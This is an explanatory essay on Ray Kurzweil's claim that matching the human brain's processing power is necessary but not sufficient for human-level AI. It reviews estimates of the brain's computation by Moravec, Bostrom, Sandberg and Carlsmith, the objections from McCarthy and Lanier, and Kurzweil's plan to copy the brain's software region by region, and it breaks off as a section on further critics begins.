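# Kurzweil's claim that matching the brain's processing power is not enough to reproduce its abilities

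## What the claim says, and how the brain's processing power is estimated

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has published forecasts about computing for more than three decades. He predicted that cheap computers would match the processing power of the human brain around 2019 or 2020. Processing power here means the number of elementary operations that a system performs per second, whatever it uses them for. Kurzweil said more than once that his forecast did not mean the computers of 2020 would think like people. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a contribution to the journal *Partisan Review*, he granted that having very fast computers "isn't necessarily going to give us human intelligence". Three years later, in his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that hardware capacity "is necessary but not sufficient" and that understanding "the software of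 intelligence" is "even more critical". AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, reproduces the passage on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and traces it to page 126 of the book.

Kurzweil has warned that processing power is not enough for about as long as he has forecast that computers will match the brain's. In a November 1992 column for *Library Journal*, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he predicted that a personal machine would reach the brain's speed by 2012 and its memory by 2019. A few paragraphs later he warned that speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence". He later postponed the date for speed by seven or eight years but kept the warning.

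Write P for processing power at least equal to the brain's, S for the right organisation and content (the software of intelligence), and I for human-level intelligence. The claim then has three parts:

1. If a machine has I, it has P. Power is necessary.
2. A machine can have P and lack I. Power alone is not sufficient.
3. A machine that has both P and S has I. Organisation and content supply the rest.

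A computer that runs as fast as a brain but shows no intelligence is consistent with Kurzweil's claim. A human-level system running on a computer far weaker than a brain would refute his view that matching the brain's power is necessary. If a machine had that power and a faithful copy of the brain's organisation but still lacked some human ability, this would cast doubt on the idea that software supplies the rest. In *One Half an Argument*, an essay on Edge, Kurzweil named the human brain as the source of that software and said researchers would study the brain until they could program its methods.

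### Hardware, software and units of power

Hardware is the physical machine, and software is the stored programs, settings and data that determine what the machine does next. The two can be separated because engineers build computers in layers. According to an article in The New Atlantis, each layer needs the one beneath it but could work with a different one in its place, so the same abstract machine could run on magnetic storage or, in principle, on a strip of painted paper tape. Forecasters of machine intelligence apply this distinction to the brain, treating the neurons as hardware.

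Kurzweil's phrase covers more than a program in the everyday sense. "Organisation" includes the pattern of connections between neurons, which varies across brain regions, and "content" includes what a person has learned. He pointed out in 1992 that people spend at least a couple of decades learning before they are considered ready for most useful work, so a perfect copy of the brain's architecture without any learned content would still need a long education.

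Processing power is measured in several units. Kurzweil uses calculations per second (cps), a loose measure because each estimator decides what counts as a calculation. Later work mostly uses floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and the other main figure in this debate, used millions of instructions per second (MIPS). These units do not convert exactly. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted a curve to the ratings of real machines, and Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, used it to convert Moravec's figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That threefold difference is small compared with the disagreements described below.

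None of these units measures memory. Moravec guessed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, stores about one byte, or 100 million megabytes in total. He found that computers over the decades had roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and by his estimates the brain has the same ratio.

### Copying neurons and copying what they do

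A programmer can use processing power to run either of two kinds of brain-like system. A neuron-level simulation computes the activity of individual neurons and their connections, which is supposed to produce the behaviour. A functional equivalent does what a brain region does without copying how its cells do it.

Simulating the neurons that perform a task can take far more computing power than performing the task directly. Moravec (2000) observed in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that when a person works through a sum, tens of billions of neurons process about one digit a second. A computer that simulated all those neurons would have to be enormous just to add two numbers, which a pocket calculator does with a few circuits. Nobody knows whether perception or conversation has a shortcut of that size, and much of the disagreement over the brain's processing power comes from different guesses about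 this.

Moravec explained this trade-off in another essay of the same year, *Ripples and Puddles*. Copying the brain in finer detail takes more computing power, because the programmer gives up the chance to look for efficient methods, but it makes the programming easier. With good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, the simulated neurons would find the edge of a table without anyone having to discover how the brain does it.

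This complicates Kurzweil's formula. If knowledge of the brain's methods can replace raw speed, and speed can to some extent replace knowledge, then the amount of processing power needed depends on the software.

### Multiplying out the connections

The simplest estimates count the brain's parts and multiply. Kurzweil's sum in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is the one he had already printed in his column of 1992:

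- 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each = 10¹⁴ connections
- 10¹⁴ connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil assumed that all the brain's connections work at the same time and that one signal through one connection counts as one calculation. In 2005 he used a figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he described as enough for "functional emulation of human intelligence" (quoted in Grace).

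The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a similar calculation with 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second through each synapse, and 5 bits of information per signal. Across all the brain's neurons, this comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, since the brain often seems to use large groups of neurons firing together to make one message stand out from the noise.

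Both sums depend on a high signalling rate. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for a study summarised in his *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). It was published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted the figure for its own forecasts of AI. He found it most plausible that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. If that rate replaces 200 in Kurzweil's sum and the other two inputs stay the same, the best-known figure in the debate shrinks by a factor of 200 to 2,000, to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. It could grow again if each signal takes more than one operation to model.

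### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec distrusted this way of counting. What matters, he wrote in a reply to critics, is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it". He looked instead for a piece of nervous tissue whose job programmers already knew how to do, worked out what the job costs on a computer, and scaled up. The tissue was the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye that begins the processing of images. The fullest version comes from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and it has four steps:

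1. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries information about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the whole set refreshes about ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. A million detections, at 100 instructions each, ten times a second, come to 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
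4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Divided among 100 billion neurons, 10¹⁴ instructions per second leaves 1,000 for each. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can emit up to 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate instead assumes very efficient programs, each of which does the job of about a thousand neurons at once. Such programs existed for edge detection but not for most of the rest of the brain, so the estimate already assumes much of the missing software that Kurzweil's claim is about.

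Moravec used chess to check the estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for the whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This result fits the estimate but does little to test it, because nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power to win, a third would have sounded plausible too.

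Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weak step in Moravec's estimate, and his result changed with the method he used. He wrote in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. He defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should maximise useful computation per unit of tissue, regardless of the number of cells.

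Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, objected in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is flat, highly optimised and unusually regular, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might pack in far more computing. He made his own rough estimate by treating cortical columns, groups of about 100 neurons, as single units. Some 10⁸ columns with 10¹⁴ links between them, each carrying 100 signals a second, give 10¹⁶ events per second, a hundred times Moravec's result. Moravec answered that an estimate based on the retina could be too high or too low. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, evolution may have made it more efficient than other tissue, or may have been unable to give it better designs that the rest of the brain could adopt. By 2000 he was calling the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

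Moravec's estimate for the retina may also be too low. Carlsmith pointed out that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus has failed to appear, and adapt to changes of light. Artificial neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest that the retina alone needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's 10⁹, though Carlsmith was very unsure of those numbers and suspected that the networks use more operations than necessary. The factor for scaling up from the retina to the whole brain could be anything from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The resulting estimate for the brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second using Moravec's retina figure, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ using the neural-network figures.

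### How much detail to copy

In a 2008 study of whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing power needed at each level of biological detail. Grace lists the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. A network of simplified neurons that exchange spikes, the electrical pulses by which neurons signal, needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A model that also follows the electrical behaviour of the cell membranes needs 10²² FLOP/s. A model that also includes the metabolome, the small molecules involved in each cell's chemistry, needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The study did not settle which level would be enough to reproduce a mind.

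Carlsmith's main method was to work out how much detail a model of the brain can leave out. He argued that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces the signalling can ignore the rest of the chemistry. He started from about 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and the low firing rates given above, which give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each arrival, and 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires. Each allowance gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning, the slow change of synapses with experience, was a large uncertainty, but he thought it would plausibly fit within the same range. He also judged that the brain's other signalling mechanisms, such as slower chemical messengers, might be important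 without adding much to the total.

Taking all his methods together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. Neuroscientists still cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving, and this and similar gaps made him pessimistic about how robust any such estimate can be.

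| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Instructions in efficient programs, scaled up from the retina | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns of about 100 neurons | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 1992 and 1999 | Signals through every connection, 200 a second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Bits passing through every synapse | 10¹⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, in Grace | Simulated spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
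| The same study | Electrical state of the cells | 10²² |
| The same study | Chemistry of the cells | 10²⁵ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signalling between cells, with inner detail left out | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

The highest estimate in the table is a trillion times the lowest. Better measurements would narrow the gap only a little, because the estimates are mostly answers to different questions. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's results, assuming that somebody has written excellent programs. Kurzweil and Bostrom counted signals. The highest figures from 2008 are for simulating living cells, most of whose chemistry may have nothing to do with thinking. Grace calculated that, at 2015 computing prices, an hour of brain-equivalent hardware cost about $3 on Moravec's figure, $1,000 on Kurzweil's 2005 figure and $1 trillion on the highest 2008 figure. She estimated that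 prices fell tenfold about every four years. At that rate, the price based on the highest figure would take more than forty years to fall to the price based on the lowest. A statement that computers "reached the brain's power" in a particular year therefore means little unless the speaker says which estimate it is based on.

The estimates also do not show how much processing power is "necessary". A good estimate of the brain's power shows only how much would be enough for a machine with the right software. Carlsmith compared his task to that of someone who wants to build a bridge and has only one existing bridge to look at. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not the smallest number that would do, and if the bridge is made of steel, it is not even clear what its "equivalent" in bricks would mean. Evolution had to work within limits on space, energy and genome size, and could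 never start again from scratch, so an engineer might find a more efficient design. It is therefore much safer to say that human-level intelligence needs a great deal of processing power than to say that it needs 10¹⁶ cps.

### Moravec's case for raw power

Kurzweil's claim qualifies the older, blunter view that AI had made disappointing progress mainly because its computers were far too weak. Moravec came to believe this in the 1970s, as a student working on computer vision at Stanford University. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared the PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, with the human nervous system in two ways. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to carry out one simple operation on a picture of a million points. He estimated that the visual system performs about ten thousand such operations every second, which would make it 1.6 million times faster.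 He also treated each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that can change state a thousand times a second, and again got a factor of about a million.

He compared the problem to flight. Inventors who lacked a strong enough engine had a heartbreaking time, but once they had clumsy aeroplanes to experiment on, they could refine the aerodynamics. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he added that the shortage of computing power was distorting the field, because researchers spent their effort looking for efficient methods that might not exist.

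Moravec's doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held nearly the opposite view. He thought existing computers were fast enough, and used to joke that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs on the scale of two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. Moravec had asserted that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test: if only speed is missing, a slow computer should still get the right answer, just later. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, less than two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. Moravec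 had already used several times that much computer time, so he should already have been able to demonstrate it.

It is a good argument against the idea that researchers in 1976 had the programs and were only waiting for machines to run them. It is less effective against another claim in Moravec's essay, that more computing power speeds up the search for programs. Someone who waits nine hours for each picture can try very few ideas in a year. McCarthy partly conceded this when he said that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

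By 1998 Moravec had historical evidence to support his view. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because funding shrank and laboratories moved to smaller and cheaper models. After 1990 the power of these machines doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and long-stalled projects began to work. Programs read printed text and took dictation, and experimental vehicles followed roads over long distances. He also ranked computer vision tasks by the processing power they need: tracking a white line takes 1 MIPS, following a road takes 100, and a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings takes 1,000.

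The economist Robin Hanson thought that Moravec had picked cases that suited his argument. In the peer commentary, Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech, handwriting and chess because these fields seemed to need more computing power than was available. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knows, and Moravec had not shown a link between progress on those problems and computer speed. Hanson also asked whether AI would advance faster if most researchers were dismissed and the rest were given supercomputers.

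Moravec made most of his concessions about software in his answers. He wrote that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second, and that other bottlenecks would appear if someone handed a few researchers vast computing power overnight. In his toy model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations get enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with all the money spent on their machines get it in year 14. He rejected the faster option because ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. In this model, the power can therefore arrive before the software is finished. Still, he wrote, "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI."

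He went further in *Ripples and Puddles*, where he admitted that the most efficient programs with human intelligence "might be superhumanly difficult" to devise, but he proposed to do without them. Learning programs had already replaced hand-written rules in reading and speech recognition as machines grew faster, and he expected a commercial robot industry to develop the remaining abilities in small steps, as evolution had done with animals. He estimated that evolution took at most about 10¹⁸ lives, including all the failures, to find intelligence, so a search can succeed even without foresight, and engineers can plan theirs.

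A review of Moravec's book *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books oversimplified his view, presenting him as taking it almost for granted that a modern computer could do whatever brains do, given enough extra power and capacity. Carlsmith was fairer, noting that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized the software problem and offered further arguments to address it. They differed in emphasis and in the kind of help they counted on. Moravec thought that software would follow hardware without too long a delay and without requiring a major theory. Kurzweil considered software the more critical of the two, so he needed to explain how anyone would obtain it by the 2020s.

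## 1999 to 2005: Kurzweil's argument that the brain itself would supply the software

Kurzweil's explanation was that researchers would copy the software from the brain. He developed the idea in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and in talks and essays over the next few years, and he gave it a whole chapter of his 2005 book. Put in order, the argument has six steps:

1. Around 2019 or 2020, $1,000 buys a computer with the brain's processing power.
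2. Without the brain's methods, that computer is only a very fast calculator.
3. Brain scanners, and the models that researchers build from scans, improve exponentially, which means by a constant factor each year.
4. Researchers model the brain's several hundred regions one at a time, until they can program what each region does.
5. People educate the resulting machine, as they would a child but much faster.
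6. By 2029 the machine has human-level intelligence.

The first date changed from 2019 to 2020 between the two books. Kurzweil's publisher traces the second, the forecast of human-level intelligence by 2029, to both books.

In *The Singularity*, a talk published on Edge, Kurzweil said that many observers already accepted the hardware forecast. He called the software "more controversial", and he agreed with the doubters about step 2 but not about steps 3 and 4.

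In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil counted musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, physical movement through the world and appropriate responses to emotion as parts of human-level ability. His test for 2029 was the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. AI Impacts notes that he bet on a machine passing it by that year. In his essay on Edge, he had insisted that the conversation be unrestricted and dismissed an annual contest with set topics as a "narrow Turing test". Even an unrestricted conversation would test only some of the abilities he listed.

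### A rock with more computation than a brain

In the book's chapter on hardware, Kurzweil gives an extreme illustration of step 2 by comparing a brain with an ordinary rock of roughly the same weight. A kilogram of rock has about 10²⁵ atoms, whose states could encode about 10²⁷ bits. By his count, each bit changes at least 10¹⁵ times a second, which gives 10⁴² changes per second. If each change counts as a calculation, the rock is ten trillion times as powerful as all the human brains on Earth combined, even on his highest estimate of a brain's power.

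Almost none of this is any use. Someone could drop the rock from a known height and time its fall, which would answer one small problem in mechanics. Kurzweil generously rated that at one calculation per second. He then divided the useful part by the theoretical capacity, for calculation and for memory:

| | Theoretical capacity | Useful part | Useful fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, calculations per second | 10⁴² | 1 | 10⁻⁴² |
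| Brain, calculations per second | 10⁴² | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| Rock, bits of memory | 10²⁷ | 10³ | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Brain, bits of memory | 10²⁷ | 10¹³ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

The brain's whole advantage comes from the arrangement of its matter. The rock's atoms are just as busy, but their structure is mostly random.

Kurzweil also had a rule that when two methods give the same result, only the computation needed by the simpler one counts as useful. Under this rule, speed has no value apart from the results it produces. The table therefore gives the brain 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for reproducing what it does, instead of the 10¹⁹ he thought it would take to simulate every detail inside its neurons.

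The comparison with a rock is less informative about computers, because nobody can load a program into a rock. An engineer would have to rebuild it atom by atom to make it think, whereas a computer of 2020 could run the right program as soon as somebody had written it. The computer's lack of organisation is therefore a much smaller problem than the rock's, and Kurzweil expected people to fix it in about ten years.

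### Copying the brain region by region

Kurzweil thought AI had borrowed little from the brain because nobody had the tools to see in detail how the brain works. Chess programs, for example, searched enormous trees of moves and countermoves, while human players recognised patterns. He expected better instruments to let AI researchers borrow more. He considered the brain the best available example of an intelligent process, and no patent prevented researchers from copying it.

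Kurzweil compared the difficulty to that of engineers trying to work out how an unfamiliar computer operates. If they can only put magnetic sensors around the case, they might notice that one circuit board and the hard disk become active whenever the machine updates a database. They learn roughly where and when things happen, but very little about how. Brain scanning in 2005 was at this stage. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks oxygen in the blood, could resolve details of one to three millimetres and took a few seconds. Magnetoencephalography, which picks up magnetic fields outside the skull, could time events to a millisecond but locate them only to within a centimetre, and neither method could show the activity of a single neuron.

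Kurzweil expected scanners to reveal how the brain works, much as engineers study a circuit by probing particular points and following the signals. He wrote that the resolution of scanners outside the skull was doubling about every year, measured by volume. Going from one millimetre to a hundredth of a millimetre, about the width of a neuron's cell body, requires a millionfold gain in resolution by volume, or about twenty doublings. On his trend, scanners would therefore reach single neurons around 2025. For finer detail, his software forecast depended on nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, which nobody had built but which he expected in the 2020s. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and record nearby neurons.

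Kurzweil thought researchers would need to scan only enough of a brain region to reveal its wiring pattern, not map every connection. A region may contain billions of neurons, but they belong to a limited number of types and their wiring repeats. He supported this by pointing to the small size of the human genome. He also held that a region is often easier to describe than the neurons inside it. The equations for a single transistor are complicated, yet an engineer can use a few formulas to describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers.

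The transistor comparison assumes part of what Kurzweil needed to establish. Engineers design multiplying circuits so that their users can ignore the physics of transistors. The brain evolved without any need for its levels to be separate in this way. Some regions may have a short description, but researchers can find that out only by studying each one.

### Watts's model of hearing

Kurzweil's main evidence that the method works was a model by Lloyd Watts, a neuroscientist who studied hearing. Watts collected findings from dozens of other neurobiologists about the types of neurons in the auditory system and their connections. He used these to build a mathematical model of how each stage represents and transforms sound, and what it passes on. According to *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, the model covered about fifteen regions. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that it had five parallel pathways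 and ran as software in real time, locating and identifying sounds much as human hearing does.

Watts gave the model the same hearing tests that psychologists give to people, and Kurzweil reported very similar results but printed no scores. The model could also pick out a voice coming from a particular place in a noisy room. Watts used it to process sound before a speech recogniser tried to identify the words. Earlier recognisers had failed in background noise, and Kurzweil presented this combination as the first to overcome the problem.

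Watts's model is real support for step 4, because Watts started from anatomical findings and produced a useful program without simulating every neuron. It is also a favourable case. Researchers know what the early auditory system is for, can play it any sound they like, and can compare the program's answers with a listener's. No comparable test exists for a region that helps someone plan a journey or understand a joke, because nobody can state precisely what such a region receives and what it should produce. Watts's model also relied on a conventional recogniser to identify the words, so it is no evidence about how the brain understands speech. Fifteen regions out of several hundred is about 5 per cent of the total, and they are probably the easier ones.

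In the talk published on Edge, Kurzweil said that researchers had detailed models of several dozen brain regions. He also cited implants, including cochlear implants for deafness and a device for Parkinson's disease that he described as replacing the neurons the disease destroys. The implants are weaker evidence than Watts's model. A cochlear implant sends signals to the auditory nerve, and the patient's brain still has to interpret them. An electrode can relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease without computing what the lost neurons computed.

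### What the ten years were for

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that $1,000 would buy the brain's processing power about a decade before the software for human-level intelligence would be ready.

Kurzweil allotted nearly the whole decade to scanning the brain and modelling its regions, and very little of it to education. He knew from his own business that teaching a machine could be slow. One of his companies spent years training a research computer to recognise continuous speech, playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its mistakes. But only one machine had to be trained, because anyone could then copy the finished patterns to another computer in seconds, whereas each child has to learn a language from the beginning. He estimated that a human-level machine could get through a twenty-year education in a few weeks or even days. This is plausible for reading, but it is harder to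 see how a machine could speed up learning to handle objects and deal with people, since objects and people respond at their own speed.

The ten years also understate how long he expected software to lag behind the first adequate hardware. His date of 2020 is for a $1,000 computer, and buyers who could spend more would have the same power much sooner. Kurzweil put the largest supercomputers of 2005 at over 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ he thought sufficient. He believed that the computing power available for a given price was doubling every year. If the largest supercomputers had sped up at the same rate, they would have reached 10¹⁶ around 2012. Some laboratories would then have had a machine with the brain's power for about seventeen years before anyone could make it think like a person.

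Meanwhile, Kurzweil expected hardware to keep improving until, by 2030, $1,000 of computing would match about a thousand human brains, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second. This equalled his estimate for simulating the brain down to the details inside its neurons. If researchers still could not explain a region, programmers would then have enough computing power to copy it in detail without fully understanding it. Moravec had described the same use of computing power in place of knowledge. The book is inconsistent about the size of the surplus, however. A few pages later, Kurzweil gave a figure for the early 2030s of 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000, or only ten brains, unless the buyer used specialised chips and borrowed idle computers over the internet.

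### Lanier's objection and the six-year doubling

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) rejected the belief that faster hardware would bring better software. He accepted Moore's law, which he described as the doubling of computing speed at a given cost about every year and a half. But he called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that programmers seemed unable to write much better software as computers became much faster.

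Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Around 1990 it took about an hour. By 2000 his laptop was faster and larger in every respect, but he had to let the program run overnight. One reason is that for most problems, doubling the data more than doubles the work. Another is that computer parts improve at different rates, and his hard disks had grown faster than the connections that carried data to and from them. Large programs also accumulate old code written for other purposes, and each piece can clash with the rest. Lanier called the result brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends". He admitted he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

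He also considered whether software might avoid the problem by improving itself, for instance if a neural network grew large enough to rewrite its own operating system. In every case he knew of, things that changed quickly changed only a little. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Somebody would also have to write the program that started the process, and he saw no evidence that people could. He concluded that Moore's law would not overcome these difficulties without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) denied that such achievements were inevitably arriving faster, and expected Kurzweil to disagree.

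Kurzweil (2001) named the brain as the source of the software in the Edge essay *One Half of an Argument*, which he began by disputing Lanier's facts. He invited Lanier to try doing modern work on a fifteen-year-old computer. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a speech recogniser that had a 1,000-word vocabulary, could not handle continuous speech and needed three hours of training. In 2001 a $50 program had a 100,000-word vocabulary, handled continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. Vocabulary per dollar had therefore grown 10,000-fold in sixteen years, doubling about every fourteen months. Some of the gain must have come from faster processors and a larger market, so it does not measure progress in software alone.

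Kurzweil's more careful figure was for the productivity of programmers. He said that three or four people in his companies could do in a few months what a team of a dozen or more had needed at least a year for a quarter of a century earlier. From experience of this kind he estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, against about one year for the computing power that a given sum could buy. Over the 28 years from 2001 to 2029, his two rates give very different totals:

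- Software productivity doubles 28 ÷ 6 ≈ 4.7 times, and 2⁴·⁷ is about 25.
- Hardware for a given price doubles 28 times, and 2²⁸ is about 270 million.

By Kurzweil's own numbers, hardware outgrows programming by a factor of about ten million. He had answered the charge that software was not improving, but he had also confirmed Lanier's more important point that it was not keeping up with hardware. A 25-fold gain means that four programmers in 2029 could do the work of a hundred in 2001. That would greatly help people who knew what to write, but it would do little for human-level intelligence, because in 2001 nobody could have given even a thousand programmers a specification for it.

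Kurzweil needed another source for the specification, and he named the brain. Lanier had accused believers in thinking machines of relying on a *deus ex machina*, a solution that drops in from outside the plot. Kurzweil objected that he had "a specific and detailed scenario". If researchers can learn the methods by studying the brain, they need fewer of the unforeseen intellectual achievements that Lanier asked for, or perhaps none. A slow rise in programmers' productivity might then be enough, because they would be translating an existing design.

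Kurzweil wrote that reverse engineering the brain was not "the only route" to human-level machines, and that its results would feed into research alongside other methods. He did not expect programmers to write out human intelligence link by link, as the builders of the CYC project were trying to do with common-sense knowledge, or a giant simulation of evolution to produce it unaided. But in his own field, pattern recognition, he worked with self-organising methods, such as neural networks, which adjust themselves to examples and can show subtle behaviour that their designers did not predict. With these methods, faster hardware helps to produce the software, because a computer that can process more recordings learns more about speech without a programmer having to write the rules. The 25-fold figure for productivity therefore does not limit what software can do.

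In 2001, Kurzweil used self-organising methods mainly to answer the complaint that software is brittle, and warned that they were not "an easy short cut" to intelligence. If reverse engineering the brain had failed, he could still have argued that machines could in principle reach human level, but his predicted date would have lost most of its support because he based his schedule for the software on when the brain would be understood.

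### Whether the understanding would arrive on time

AI Impacts reconstructed the argument Kurzweil made for this schedule in *The Singularity Is Near*. According to that argument, researchers already turn brain data into working models quickly, and the resolution of scanning tools and the size of the databases that hold scans and models both double every year. Modelling follows closely behind the data, so it must also be growing exponentially. The group objects that this shows only that software will develop fast "in some sense". Kurzweil never measures the pace of understanding in years or compares it with the pace of hardware, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready in time.

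The doublings Kurzweil lists are all of instruments and data, and understanding may grow much more slowly than the data it depends on. His favourite precedent, the sequencing of the human genome, illustrates the difference. In the mid-1980s, he wrote, biochemists had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many of them thought the rest would take centuries. About thirteen annual doublings multiply a rate of work by ten thousand, and the sceptics were wrong. But sequencing is data collection, and because the genome has a known number of letters, anyone could count how many remained. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, Kurzweil said that researchers had most of the genome's raw data but still needed to understand it, and that work on the brain was at an even earlier stage.

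Other readers had similar doubts about how Kurzweil chose his trends. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* called his chapter on exponential growth a wake-up call for people unused to thinking about it, but suggested that he had picked examples that fit and left out the many technologies that do not. A commenter on the review complained that he predicted the triumph of solar power from total installed capacity, when his argument required the cost per watt. His case about the brain has a similar weakness, since he measured what was easy to count and drew conclusions about something else. Lanier had asked whether he was choosing points to fit his curves, and Kurzweil had answered that the curves became clearer as he added more points. That is a fair defence of the trend in computing, for which he had a century of machines to plot, but he had no such series for knowledge of how the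 brain works.

The number of regions that researchers have modelled would be a better measure. If the brain has 300 regions and Watts's fifteen were the only ones finished in 2002, reaching 300 by 2029 takes just over four doublings in 27 years, or about one every six years. Kurzweil saw scanning double annually, so his date could be met even if understanding grew far more slowly than data. This calculation assumes that regions for language and planning are no harder to model than regions for hearing. It also leaves no time for joining the models together, which may be most of the work.

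Kurzweil's deadlines were looser than a forecast for a single year suggests. In July 2001 he called it "a conservative scenario" to expect detailed models of all the brain's regions within thirty years, or by 2031, two years after the machine that was supposed to use them was due. The following year he shortened the period to twenty-five years, or 2027, which left two years to assemble and educate the machine. He allowed in the Edge talk that the work might finish much sooner. Still, the deadline moved four years earlier in a forecast made only one year later, and he reported no new measurement to explain the change.

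Kurzweil left software out of his calculation for 2045, the year for which he predicted the Singularity, a transformation of human life by extremely rapid technological change. According to AI Impacts, he got that date by projecting that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, his figure for all living human brains combined. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computers, each year's new machines would have a billion times that power. This gives a date for superhuman intelligence only if researchers have already found the software. AI Impacts concluded that settling the matter would take better measures of progress in neuroscience and a better idea of how much that progress helps anyone build an intelligent machine.

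## 1999 to 2002: Critics who deny that a simulated brain would understand or judge

Lanier and AI Impacts doubted that researchers would have the software of intelligence in time. Other critics rejected the last part of Kurzweil's claim, that a machine with both the brain's processing power and its organisation would have human-level intelligence.

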